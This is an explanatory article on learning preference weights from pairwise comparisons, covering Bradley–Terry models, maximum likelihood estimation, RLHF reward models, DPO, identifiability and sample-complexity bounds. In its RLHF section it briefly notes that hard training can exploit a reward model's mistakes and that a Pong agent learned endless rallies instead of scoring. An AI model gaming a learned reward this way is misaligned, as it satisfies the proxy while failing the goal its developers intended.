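# Learning Preference Weights from Pairwise Comparisons as a Model of Reward Learning from Human Feedback

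## What are preference weights, and how does a comparison reveal them?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. In the simplest version, a person looks at pairs of things and says which one in each pair is better. With enough comparisons, a statistician can estimate how much each property of the things affected the person's choices. Psychologists developed the approach in the 1920s for judgments such as which of two handwriting samples is better. Food scientists later used it for taste tests, and chess organizations rate players with a closely related method. AI developers now collect the same kind of data to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer.

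An item is one of the things under comparison, such as a chatbot's answer, a shoe or a legislative district. Its feature vector is the list of d numbers that describes it, one number for each property. For a shoe, Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suggest cost, width and material quality. The person who chooses is the rater, and the preference weights, written w, are d further numbers that measure how much each feature counts with that rater. (Bower and Balzano call them judgment weights.) A weight can be negative, as it would be for cost. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and the sum is the item's utility:

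u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

When the item is an AI output, the usual word for its utility is reward.

Suppose a rater judges answers on accuracy, brevity and warmth, with weights (1.5, 0.5, 0.3). Answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, two units less brief and equally warm, so the features differ by (1, −2, 0). The utility gap depends only on these differences and is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5 in favor of A. The accuracy weight is three times the brevity weight, so this rater values one unit of accuracy as much as three units of brevity. If A were instead one unit more accurate, three units less brief and equally warm, the two answers would tie.

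### From a utility gap to a choice

Real raters don't always choose A, even when it has the higher utility. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone noted that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He modeled each item's impression on the observer as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. In this model, the observer nearly always chooses the same item when the two are far apart on the scale, but chooses each some of the time when they are close.

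The Bradley–Terry model produces the same behavior with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 the value is one half. It climbs toward 1 as z grows and sinks toward 0 as z falls. The rule for a comparison is

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

For the two answers above, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the rater picks A about 62% of the time. A gap of 1 would raise that to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

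Doubling all three weights, to (3, 1, 0.6), leaves every trade-off between features unchanged but widens the utility gap to 1 and raises the choice probability to 73%. The ratios between the weights therefore describe the rater's tastes, and the weights' overall size describes how consistently the rater acts on them. In the all-features model, utilities depend on every feature in every comparison. Bower and Balzano's proposal instead lets raters use only some of the features for a given pair.

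Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, giving each item a positive "worth" π so that A wins with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Setting π equal to e^u gives the logistic form. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces interest in the method to sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters judge better when they face few samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available, so many authors call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect these derivations and many more in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They also note that replacing the logistic curve with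 Thurstone's normal one usually changes the fitted results very little.

Many arguments lead to the same formula, but that does not show that it describes people. Bradley's evidence was long experience with food and consumer tests, in which the model usually fitted well. When it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgment whenever such an item was in the pair.

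### Estimating the weights

A statistician cannot observe the weights w and must estimate them from the feature vectors and a record of who chose what. The standard tool is the likelihood, which is the probability of those choices under a given set of weights. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that maximizes this probability.

Suppose accuracy is the only feature, and a rater compares ten pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is one unit more accurate than the other, and the rater picks the more accurate answer seven times. If the weight on accuracy is w, each of those seven picks had probability σ(w) and each of the other three had probability 1 − σ(w), so the likelihood is σ(w)⁷ × (1 − σ(w))³. At w = 0, where accuracy has no effect on the choice, the likelihood is about 0.0010. At w = 2 it is about 0.0007, because a rater with that weight would be unlikely to pick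 the less accurate answer three times. The likelihood is highest, at about 0.0022, when w is about 0.85, where σ(w) equals the observed share of 70%.

With d features and m comparisons the principle is the same. Write cᵢ for the feature vector of the item that the rater chose in comparison i, and rᵢ for that of the item the rater passed over. The estimate is

ŵ = the w that maximizes Σᵢ log σ(w · (cᵢ − rᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, m

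The formula assumes that the choices are independent. The logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum without changing which weights maximize it. Bower and Balzano point out that this is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs, and that the function to be minimized, the negative of this sum, is convex. A search for the best weights therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

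The formula also shows limits on what we can learn from comparisons. A pair that differs by (1, −2, 0) provides information only about the combination w₁ − 2w₂, not about the weight on warmth. We can learn that weight only if raters compare answers that differ in warmth. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability, so the data can determine differences in utility but not its absolute level. If the rater in the single-feature example had picked the more accurate answer ten times out of ten, the likelihood would keep rising as w grew, and there would be no finite estimate unless we added a penalty on large weights.

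Bradley analyzes a real taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. The model uses no features and gives each version its own worth. The maximum likelihood worths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Tasters preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 trials, and the model predicts 116. A formal test over all the pairs gave no reason to doubt the fit. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the worths imply that the third should win about 62% of the time.

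Features extend this kind of inference to items no rater has seen. Once w is known, we can compute the utility of any item from its feature vector. Developers need this to score millions of AI answers from a limited number of human judgments.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Weights could also be estimated by having raters mark each item from 1 to 5 and regressing the marks on the items' features, but raters use the scale differently, so average marks reflect the raters' habits as well as the items' quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert using both methods on the same paintings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.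 The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which by itself would make the rankings from comparisons less noisy, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

People who train AI systems reached the same view early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also removed human error by using exact scores from the simulator in place of human judgments. On the robot tasks, learning to predict comparisons still worked much better than learning to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

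Comparisons also have drawbacks. The rater must hold two items in mind, which is hard when each is a long text, and the outcome shows which item is better but not whether either is good. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the ratings supplied that missing absolute scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) find in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies favor comparisons, and they know of only one that argues the opposite. They argue for collecting both, because ratings are quick but bunch at the top of the scale, where comparisons can separate the best items.

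A choice also doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one option. A rater who finds A slightly better and one who finds it vastly better both choose A. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how often raters choose each option, which works only to the extent that raters choose more consistently when the difference is larger. A perfectly consistent rater chooses the preferred option 100% of the time, whether the difference is trivial or enormous. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for asking raters directly how strong their preference is, which labelers reported added roughly 6 to 10% to the time for each sample.

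### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence for language models. Developers start with a model trained to imitate good human-written answers. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They use the Bradley–Terry likelihood to fit a reward model, a network that scores every answer, to these choices. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, because hard training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues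 repeated these steps in a loop, collecting new comparisons as the system's behavior changed. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, a system learning the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

### Transitivity and cycles

If a model gives each item a single utility, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C constrain the probability that A beats C. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gaps add, or equivalently, the odds multiply. The odds that A beats C are then 4/1 × 7/3 = 28/3, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. Researchers who doubt that people are this exact can use a weaker condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes three, of differing strength, that each apply when A beats B and B beats C at least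 half the time.

- **Strong transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two percentages.
- **Moderate transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two. (Si's version is slightly stricter: the figure must exceed the smaller one unless all three are equal.)
- **Weak transitivity:** A beats C at least half the time.

With 80% and 70% as the given figures, the grades separate like this:

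| A beats C | Strong (at least 80%) | Moderate (at least 70%) | Weak (at least 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | fails | holds | holds |
| 60% | fails | fails | holds |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

In the last row, C beats A 60% of the time, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. No utilities can reproduce this cycle, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Toyoda (2026) warns in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that where transitivity fails, results from the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone models can be hard to interpret.

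Si explains that a failure of strong transitivity is enough to rule out every model in which the choice probability rises with one item's utility, falls with the other's and depends on nothing else, so replacing the logistic curve with another would not help. Such failures occur in real data. Bower and Balzano cite an experiment in which people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67%, and A beat C only 70%. In Si's snack food example, KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, yet KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61%. Both triples fail the strong condition but pass the moderate one.

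Percentages like these usually pool many people's choices, and pooling can produce the pattern by itself. Si shows that the snack figures would arise from a population in which everybody has a fixed ranking. In that population, 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last, and the other 42% hold three other orders. Pooling can even produce a full cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If one rater ranks three items A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

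## Is fitting a reward model the same calculation?

Developers give a chatbot's reward model the raw text of the prompt and the answer, not a list of features such as accuracy, brevity and warmth. The network computes its own features from the text. If those features are fixed, fitting the weights on them is the same logistic regression as before. Developers usually train the features too, which is a harder problem, but the likelihood function is the same.

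### The reward-model loss

Write R(A) for the reward that the network gives to answer A, taking its prompt into account. With m comparisons, developers minimize the loss

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ log σ(R(chosenᵢ) − R(rejectedᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, m

This is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood divided by the number of comparisons, so minimizing it gives the maximum likelihood estimate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loss to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows users' instructions.

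A language model passes text through many layers of computation. Near the end it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and a final layer turns them into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Ouyang and colleagues removed that final layer and trained the rest to output a single reward. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual replacement is a linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. If φ(A) is the list of activations for answer A, then R(A) = w · φ(A), and

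R(chosenᵢ) − R(rejectedᵢ) = w · (φ(chosenᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ))

Fitting a reward model is the same estimation problem as before if φ stays fixed, with φ(chosenᵢ) in place of cᵢ and φ(rejectedᵢ) in place of rᵢ. Liu and colleagues describe it as "a logistic regression on feature differences." The standard loss leaves out the intercept, a constant term that most logistic regressions include. Here an intercept would mean that raters favor whichever answer comes first.

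There are many more features than in the shoe example. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. A single activation also may not correspond to anything a person would name, so the fitted weights are much harder to interpret than a weight on cost or width.

### One gradient step

Networks this large learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. For one comparison between A and B, let z = φ(A) − φ(B) be the feature difference and p = σ(w · z) the predicted probability that the rater picks A. Let y be 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. The gradient of the loss is

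(p − y) z

or the predicted probability minus the observed choice, times the feature difference. A step with learning rate α replaces w with w − α(p − y)z.

The rater from the first section has weights (1.5, 0.5, 0.3) on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and compares two answers, A and B, that differ by (1, −2, 0). The model predicts that the rater will pick A with probability 62%. If the rater picks B, the gradient of the loss is 0.62 × (1, −2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to about (1.44, 0.62, 0.3), and the predicted probability of A falls to 55%. If the rater picks A, the step is smaller because the model already gave A the higher probability. The weights move to about (1.54, 0.42, 0.3), and the predicted probability of A rises to 67%. The warmth weight doesn't change in either case because the two answers are equally warm.

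If raters really pick A 62% of the time, the many small steps toward A and the fewer large steps toward B cancel on average. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the gradients sum to zero over the whole dataset. For every feature, the model's predicted total among the chosen answers then equals the actual total. If the chosen answers contain more accuracy than the model predicts, the accuracy weight is too low.

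### From hand-written features to trained ones

Early work on learning rewards for robots used features that researchers wrote by hand. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had people compare two trajectories, such as two ways of driving a simulated car among other cars. The reward was a weighted sum of a trajectory's features. The researchers kept a probability distribution over possible weights and generated each new comparison so that the answer would rule out as much of that distribution as possible. In driving simulations, this approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose or generate comparisons this way.

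Christiano and colleagues had no hand-written features for Atari games, so they trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of play. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to these sums. If the reward at each moment were a weighted sum of fixed features, we could add up the features over the clip and use ordinary logistic regression again. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a choice for each, or y = ½ in the gradient above. RankNet, a 2005 ranking method that Bower and Balzano compare with their own, had already put a neural network inside the Bradley–Terry model.

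When training updates the whole network, the features change too. The gradient of the loss still includes the error term, p − y, but this now multiplies the difference between the two answers' reward gradients, taken with respect to all the network's parameters, instead of the difference between their features. Training on one pair of answers can therefore change the features of every other answer.

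The problem also stops being convex, as a network with only two parameters shows. Suppose the reward is a × b × accuracy, and a rater has picked the answer that is one unit more accurate. The loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)). It is 0.31 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 0.69 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Here both settings give identical rewards, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In a large network, different starting points can lead to different rewards, and training isn't guaranteed to find the most probable ones.

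For this reason, the theorems about fixed features don't apply directly to most reward models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive error rates for the maximum likelihood estimate, assuming that φ is fixed and known and that the human's true reward is a weighted sum of the features. They note that InstructGPT's features could still change during reward learning, and they leave the case of slowly changing features as an open question. A developer could keep the features fixed by freezing the network and fitting only the last layer, but the frozen features might not contain everything raters care about.

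The correspondence still partly holds for the last layer. If training runs until the gradient is zero, that layer's weights are the maximum likelihood estimate for the features the network has learned, because the problem is still convex in those weights. But the network learned these features from the same comparisons. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a logistic regression treat the features as given in advance, so they would understate the uncertainty in the weights.

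### Rankings of several answers

To collect data faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Each answer appears in K − 1 pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could train on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass. It overfit after that one pass, learning peculiarities of the training comparisons that didn't carry over to new ones.

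They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. This considerably improved predictions on new comparisons. It also saved computation, since the network had to process each answer only once. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine answers counts no more in the loss than a ranking of four.

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent choices, but they aren't independent. Three answers form three pairs, and three independent choices have eight possible outcomes, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. If the answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, independent Bradley–Terry choices would form a cycle about 21% of the time, but a rater who must give a ranking can never report one. We therefore can't learn from rankings whether a rater would choose in cycles when shown the pairs separately.

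The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three answers,

P(A first, B second, C third) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)) × e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(C))

With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the Plackett–Luce probability of ranking the three answers in that order is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities instead gives 0.28, because some of the probability goes to cycles, which no ranking can produce. With only two answers, Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry.

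Zhu and colleagues proved that both ways of fitting weights to rankings converge on the true weights, in the directions that the data cover, if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the features are fixed. Splitting rankings into pairs works because any one pair from a Plackett–Luce ranking, on its own, follows the Bradley–Terry model. The full ranking likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less when there are many rankings. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. In contrast, their finite-sample error bounds grow with the ranking length K only for the full likelihood, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

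These results don't show that InstructGPT would have been better with the full likelihood, because its features were not fixed and people may not rank answers by repeatedly picking the best one left. Splitting rankings into pairs needs a weaker assumption. It can recover the right weights whenever each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, even if whole rankings don't follow Plackett–Luce. People also have trouble holding many options in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven. Some of InstructGPT's raters had to rank more than that.

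The number of pairs also overstates the information in a ranking. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no comparisons could carry 36 bits, but nine answers can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits.

Rankings have one advantage over separate pairs when raters disagree. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden groups of raters with different preferences. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

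### What we cannot learn from comparisons

Weights are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them uniquely. Some properties of a reward function stay undetermined no matter how many comparisons raters make.

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so we could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtract 2 from every answer to another without changing any choice probability. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal language model under the usual RLHF objective. The ambiguity still matters when we compare scores across prompts, because a chatbot whose answers score 3 on cooking questions and 1 on legal questions isn't necessarily better at cooking questions.

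Developers set the level of the rewards by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the rewards so that human-written answers scored zero on average. A linear reward model with the same weights for every prompt does imply reward differences between prompts, but only if no prompt has its own added constant. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot test that assumption. Comparisons between different situations would help. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared clips that generally began from different states of the game or robot, so their choices did provide information about how those states compare.

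Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards unless we fix the amount of noise in the raters' choices. Suppose we divide the reward difference by a "temperature" s, so that a higher s means noisier choices and P(A preferred to B) = σ((R(A) − R(B)) / s). Doubling both the rewards and s leaves every probability the same. Zhu and colleagues set s to 1, as reward-model losses normally do. Other assumptions about noise can give a different scale. If raters prefer A 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1 implies a reward gap of 2.2. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, which raises the gap to 2.8. The scale affects the next stage of training, because developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

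Finally, just as we can't learn the weight on warmth from equally warm answers, we can't learn the weight on a combination of features that never differs between the compared items. Suppose that, in every comparison, the longer answer is also warmer by as much as it is longer, so that the feature differences have the form (a, −b, b). Weights of (1.5, 0.5, 0.3) then give a utility gap of 1.5a − 0.2b, and so do weights of (1.5, −0.5, −0.7). The two sets of weights predict the same choices for every pair in the data. But for an answer that is one unit briefer and one unit warmer than another, the first set gives a utility gap of +0.8 and the second gives −1.2, so they rank the two answers in opposite orders. A language model trained on the reward could start to write such answers even though raters never compared any.

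Bower and Balzano's first proposition states exactly when this problem is absent. In the all-features model, the weights are identifiable if and only if

span{φ(A) − φ(B) : all pairs of items A, B} = ℝᵈ

The span of a set of vectors is every vector we can build by scaling and adding them. The condition means that we can build any vector in the d-dimensional feature space from the feature differences.

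If the differences φ(A) − φ(B) do not span the whole space, some nonzero vector v is orthogonal to all of them, and adding v to w changes no choice probability. Conversely, suppose the differences span the space and two sets of weights, w and w′, give the same probability for every pair. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so w and w′ must also give the same utility gap for every pair. Then (w − w′) · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0 for every pair, which is possible only if w = w′.

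Bower and Balzano assume that the pairs come at random from all possible pairs of items. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the condition has to hold for those pairs alone. A prompt with K answers contributes at most K − 1 independent directions, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers add at most eight. A model with 4,096 features would need at least 512 such rankings, or 4,096 prompts with two answers each, before its last-layer weights could be identifiable. Estimating them accurately takes more data, especially if the answers differ only slightly in some directions.

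In a fully trained network, even perfect knowledge of the reward function wouldn't determine the parameters, as the example with a and b showed, so it is more useful to ask which reward differences the data determine. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) stresses that comparisons identify these differences only for the kinds of answers that raters have compared, and warns against treating a learned reward as a measure of people's welfare.

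### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the language model that would be optimal under the RLHF objective. This model gives answer A to a prompt with probability π(A), and the original model gives it with probability π₀(A). The reward of A is β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where β is the strength of the penalty on moving away from the original model. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) into the reward-model loss as an implicit reward and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi argue that this makes overfitting easier, because the penalty applies only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the model during training.

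Rawat gives an example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping it and −0.5 for replacing it. At high mileage, they are 0.2 and −0.5. The implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gaps between keeping and replacing are still 1.5 and 0.7, so the implicit rewards predict every choice between the two correctly. But keeping a low-mileage engine has a lower implicit reward than keeping a high-mileage one, although its true reward is five times as large.

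## How many comparisons are needed if raters weigh every feature?

Even when comparisons can determine the weights, a limited number gives only an estimate, because raters' choices are partly random. The sample complexity is the number of comparisons that is sufficient, or necessary, for a stated accuracy. If raters follow the all-features model and the features stay fixed, the squared error shrinks in proportion to d/m, where d is the number of features and m is the number of comparisons. How many comparisons this requires in practice depends on which pairs the raters see and how we want to use the weights.

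### Noise divided by curvature

In the single-feature example, a rater picked the more accurate of two answers seven times out of ten, and the estimated weight was 0.85. The same rater could easily have picked it six or eight times, which would have given an estimate of 0.41 or 1.39. We can work out the typical size of this error from the gradient of the loss.

Each comparison contributes the prediction error times the feature difference, (p − y)z, to the gradient. At the true weight, this contribution has mean zero and variance p(1 − p)z², so averaging m independent contributions reduces the noise variance to p(1 − p)z²/m.

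The curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight w. A small increase in w changes p by p(1 − p)z times that increase, so it changes the gradient by p(1 − p)z² times the increase.

If noise has pushed the average gradient at the true weight away from zero, we have to move the weight by the size of that push divided by the curvature to reach the maximum likelihood estimate, where the gradient is zero. The variance of the error is therefore the variance of the noise divided by the square of the curvature:

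[p(1 − p)z²/m] / [p(1 − p)z²]² = 1 / (m p(1 − p)z²)

With z = 1, p = 0.7 and m = 10, the variance is 0.48 and the standard error is 0.69, so ten comparisons are barely enough to show that the weight is positive. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 480 comparisons, and halving it from there takes four times as many.

With d features, there is noise and curvature in every direction of feature space. It helps to measure the error by its effect on the pairs that raters compared. If zᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i, let

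E² = the average over all m comparisons of ((ŵ − w) · zᵢ)²

E is the typical error in the utility gaps that the fitted weights imply for those pairs. In directions where the pairs differ a lot, the weights are accurate, but any remaining error counts heavily in E. In directions where the pairs hardly differ, the weights are inaccurate, but the error counts for little. If p(1 − p) is about the same for every pair, the two effects cancel, and each of the d directions contributes 1/(m p(1 − p)) to E². The total is

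E² ≈ d / (m p(1 − p))

When choices are close to even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and E² is about 4d/m. With ten features, 4,000 comparisons bring E down to 0.1, an error that shifts a choice probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. With 4,096 fixed features, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1.6 million comparisons.

### A guarantee for any number of comparisons

This calculation treats the loss as a simple parabola around the true weights, which is safe only when m is large. Zhu and colleagues prove a version, their Lemma 3.1, that holds for any m and any fixed list of pairs. They assume that no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector is longer than B, and they search for the estimate only among weights within that limit. This also rules out the infinite estimates that a perfectly consistent rater would otherwise produce. If the pairs cover every direction, then with probability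 at least 1 − δ,

E² ≤ C (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m), where γ = 1 / (e^b + 2 + e^(−b))

Here b = 2LB is the largest possible utility gap, and C is an unspecified constant. The printed lemma has LB in the exponent, but the proof uses 2LB. If the pairs leave some directions uncovered, the bound needs a small extra term.

The proof follows the same steps with inequalities in place of approximations. The fitted weights have no higher loss than the true weights, so the noise must lower the loss by at least as much as the curvature raises it. No utility gap exceeds b, so p(1 − p) is at least γ, and the curvature contributes at least γE². The noise contributes at most E times the square root of C(d + log(1/δ))/m. Combining these inequalities, dividing by γE and squaring gives the bound.

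The required confidence has little effect on the bound, because log(1/δ) is added to d. Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence raises the bound as much as adding 4.6 features.

### Why no method can do much better

No estimator can beat d/m, and a small example shows why. Suppose a weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and raters compare items that differ by one unit in that feature alone. They pick the item with more of the feature 52.5% of the time if the weight is +0.1 and 47.5% of the time if it is −0.1. After 400 comparisons, we expect 210 such picks in the first case and 190 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10. Any rule for telling the two cases apart will be wrong at least about 16% of the time in one of them.

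If there are d such features and each comparison varies only one, the same reliability takes 400d comparisons. The uncertainty in each weight is then about 0.1, so E² is about 0.01. The formula 4d/m also gives 0.01 at m = 400d.

Zhu and colleagues credit the general argument to a 2015 paper by Nihar Shah and colleagues, in which each item has its own utility and no features. The upper and lower bounds depend on d and m in the same way. But the choices in the small example are nearly even, so the example doesn't show whether the factor 1/γ² is also unavoidable.

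### The exponential factor

That factor can be enormous. For a pair with utility gap g, p(1 − p) equals 1/(e^g + 2 + e^(−g)), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The guarantee uses its value at the largest gap, b, and squares it:

| Largest utility gap b | Chance of picking the better item | e^b + 2 + e^(−b) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |

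To estimate a utility gap, we have to convert a choice probability back into a gap. Bower and Balzano point out that small errors in the probability matter most when it is close to 0 or 1. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% changes the implied gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. If every pair had a gap of 5, raters would almost never disagree with the true order, and we would learn very little about the size of the gap from each choice.

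But the difficulty justifies only one of the two factors of e^b + 2 + e^(−b). The other comes from the method of proof, which bounds the noise and the curvature separately. It uses the largest possible noise, which occurs when choices are even, and the smallest possible curvature, which occurs when every gap is b. No pair has both properties, since a predictable choice has little noise. In the large-sample calculation, p(1 − p) appears in both the noise and the curvature, and one copy cancels. Zhu and colleagues also derive this large-sample variance, which depends on an average over the compared pairs, so a few pairs with very large gaps do little harm.

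Looking only at how predictable the rater's choice is can overstate the problem with large utility gaps, because these gaps usually come from large feature differences, which are informative. With a single feature of weight 1, a comparison between items that differ by z provides p(1 − p)z² of information, where p is the probability that the rater picks the better item. This is 0.20 when the items differ by 1, peaks at about 0.44 when they differ by 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when they differ by 5. At the peak, the rater picks the better item 92% of the time. Someone who wants to learn the size of a weight therefore shouldn't show raters only near ties.

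### Error in the weights themselves

E measures the error in utility gaps, but a researcher who wants to report how much raters value brevity needs accurate weights. The natural measure of error in the weights is ‖ŵ − w‖, the square root of the summed squared errors in the d weights. This error can be large even when E is small if the compared items hardly differ along some direction of feature space.

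Bower and Balzano bound the plain error when pairs are drawn at random from a fixed collection of items. They know of no earlier result of this kind for the maximum likelihood estimate in the all-features model. Let β be the largest difference between two items in any one feature. Let λ be twice the variance of the items' features in the direction in which they vary least. (λ is zero exactly when the weights are not identifiable.) With probability at least 1 − δ, if m is large enough for the sampled pairs to represent the whole collection,

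‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ [4(e^b + 2 + e^(−b)) / λ] × √[(3β²d + 4β√d) log(4d/δ) / (6m)]

This is the paper's Corollary 1.1 with the constants written out. The squared error again falls as 1/m and grows roughly in proportion to d, but now has an extra factor of log d because the proof bounds the noise in each feature separately and then combines the results. The required number of comparisons also grows as 1/λ².

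Because all the constants are explicit, we can put numbers in. Suppose the items have ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no utility gap exceeds 1. We want a plain error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability. Each feature has variance 1/12, so λ = 1/6, and β = 1. The bound then gives

m ≥ (4 × 5.09 × 6 / 0.1)² × (30 + 12.6) × 5.99 / 6 ≈ 63 million

The requirement that the sampled pairs represent the whole collection adds nothing here, since about 900 comparisons satisfy it.

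The large-sample approximation gives a very different answer. Each weight has a variance of about 6/(m p(1 − p)), so the ten variances add up to 60/(m p(1 − p)). For a root-mean-square error of 0.1, this sum must equal 0.1², which requires m = 24,000 if every choice is nearly even and about 31,000 if every gap is as large as 1. A 90% chance of keeping the error below 0.1 requires 38,000 to 49,000 comparisons. Most gaps in this example are far below 1, so the lower figures are closer to the truth.

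The bound is thus about 1,300 times higher than even the most cautious of these approximations. We can trace the difference through the proof:

- Two steps each give up half of the curvature, which multiplies the number of comparisons by 16.
- The exponential factor enters twice instead of once, for another factor of 5.1.
- The factor 1/λ also enters twice instead of once, for another factor of 6.
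- The bound on the noise is looser than it needs to be, which adds a factor of about 2.7.

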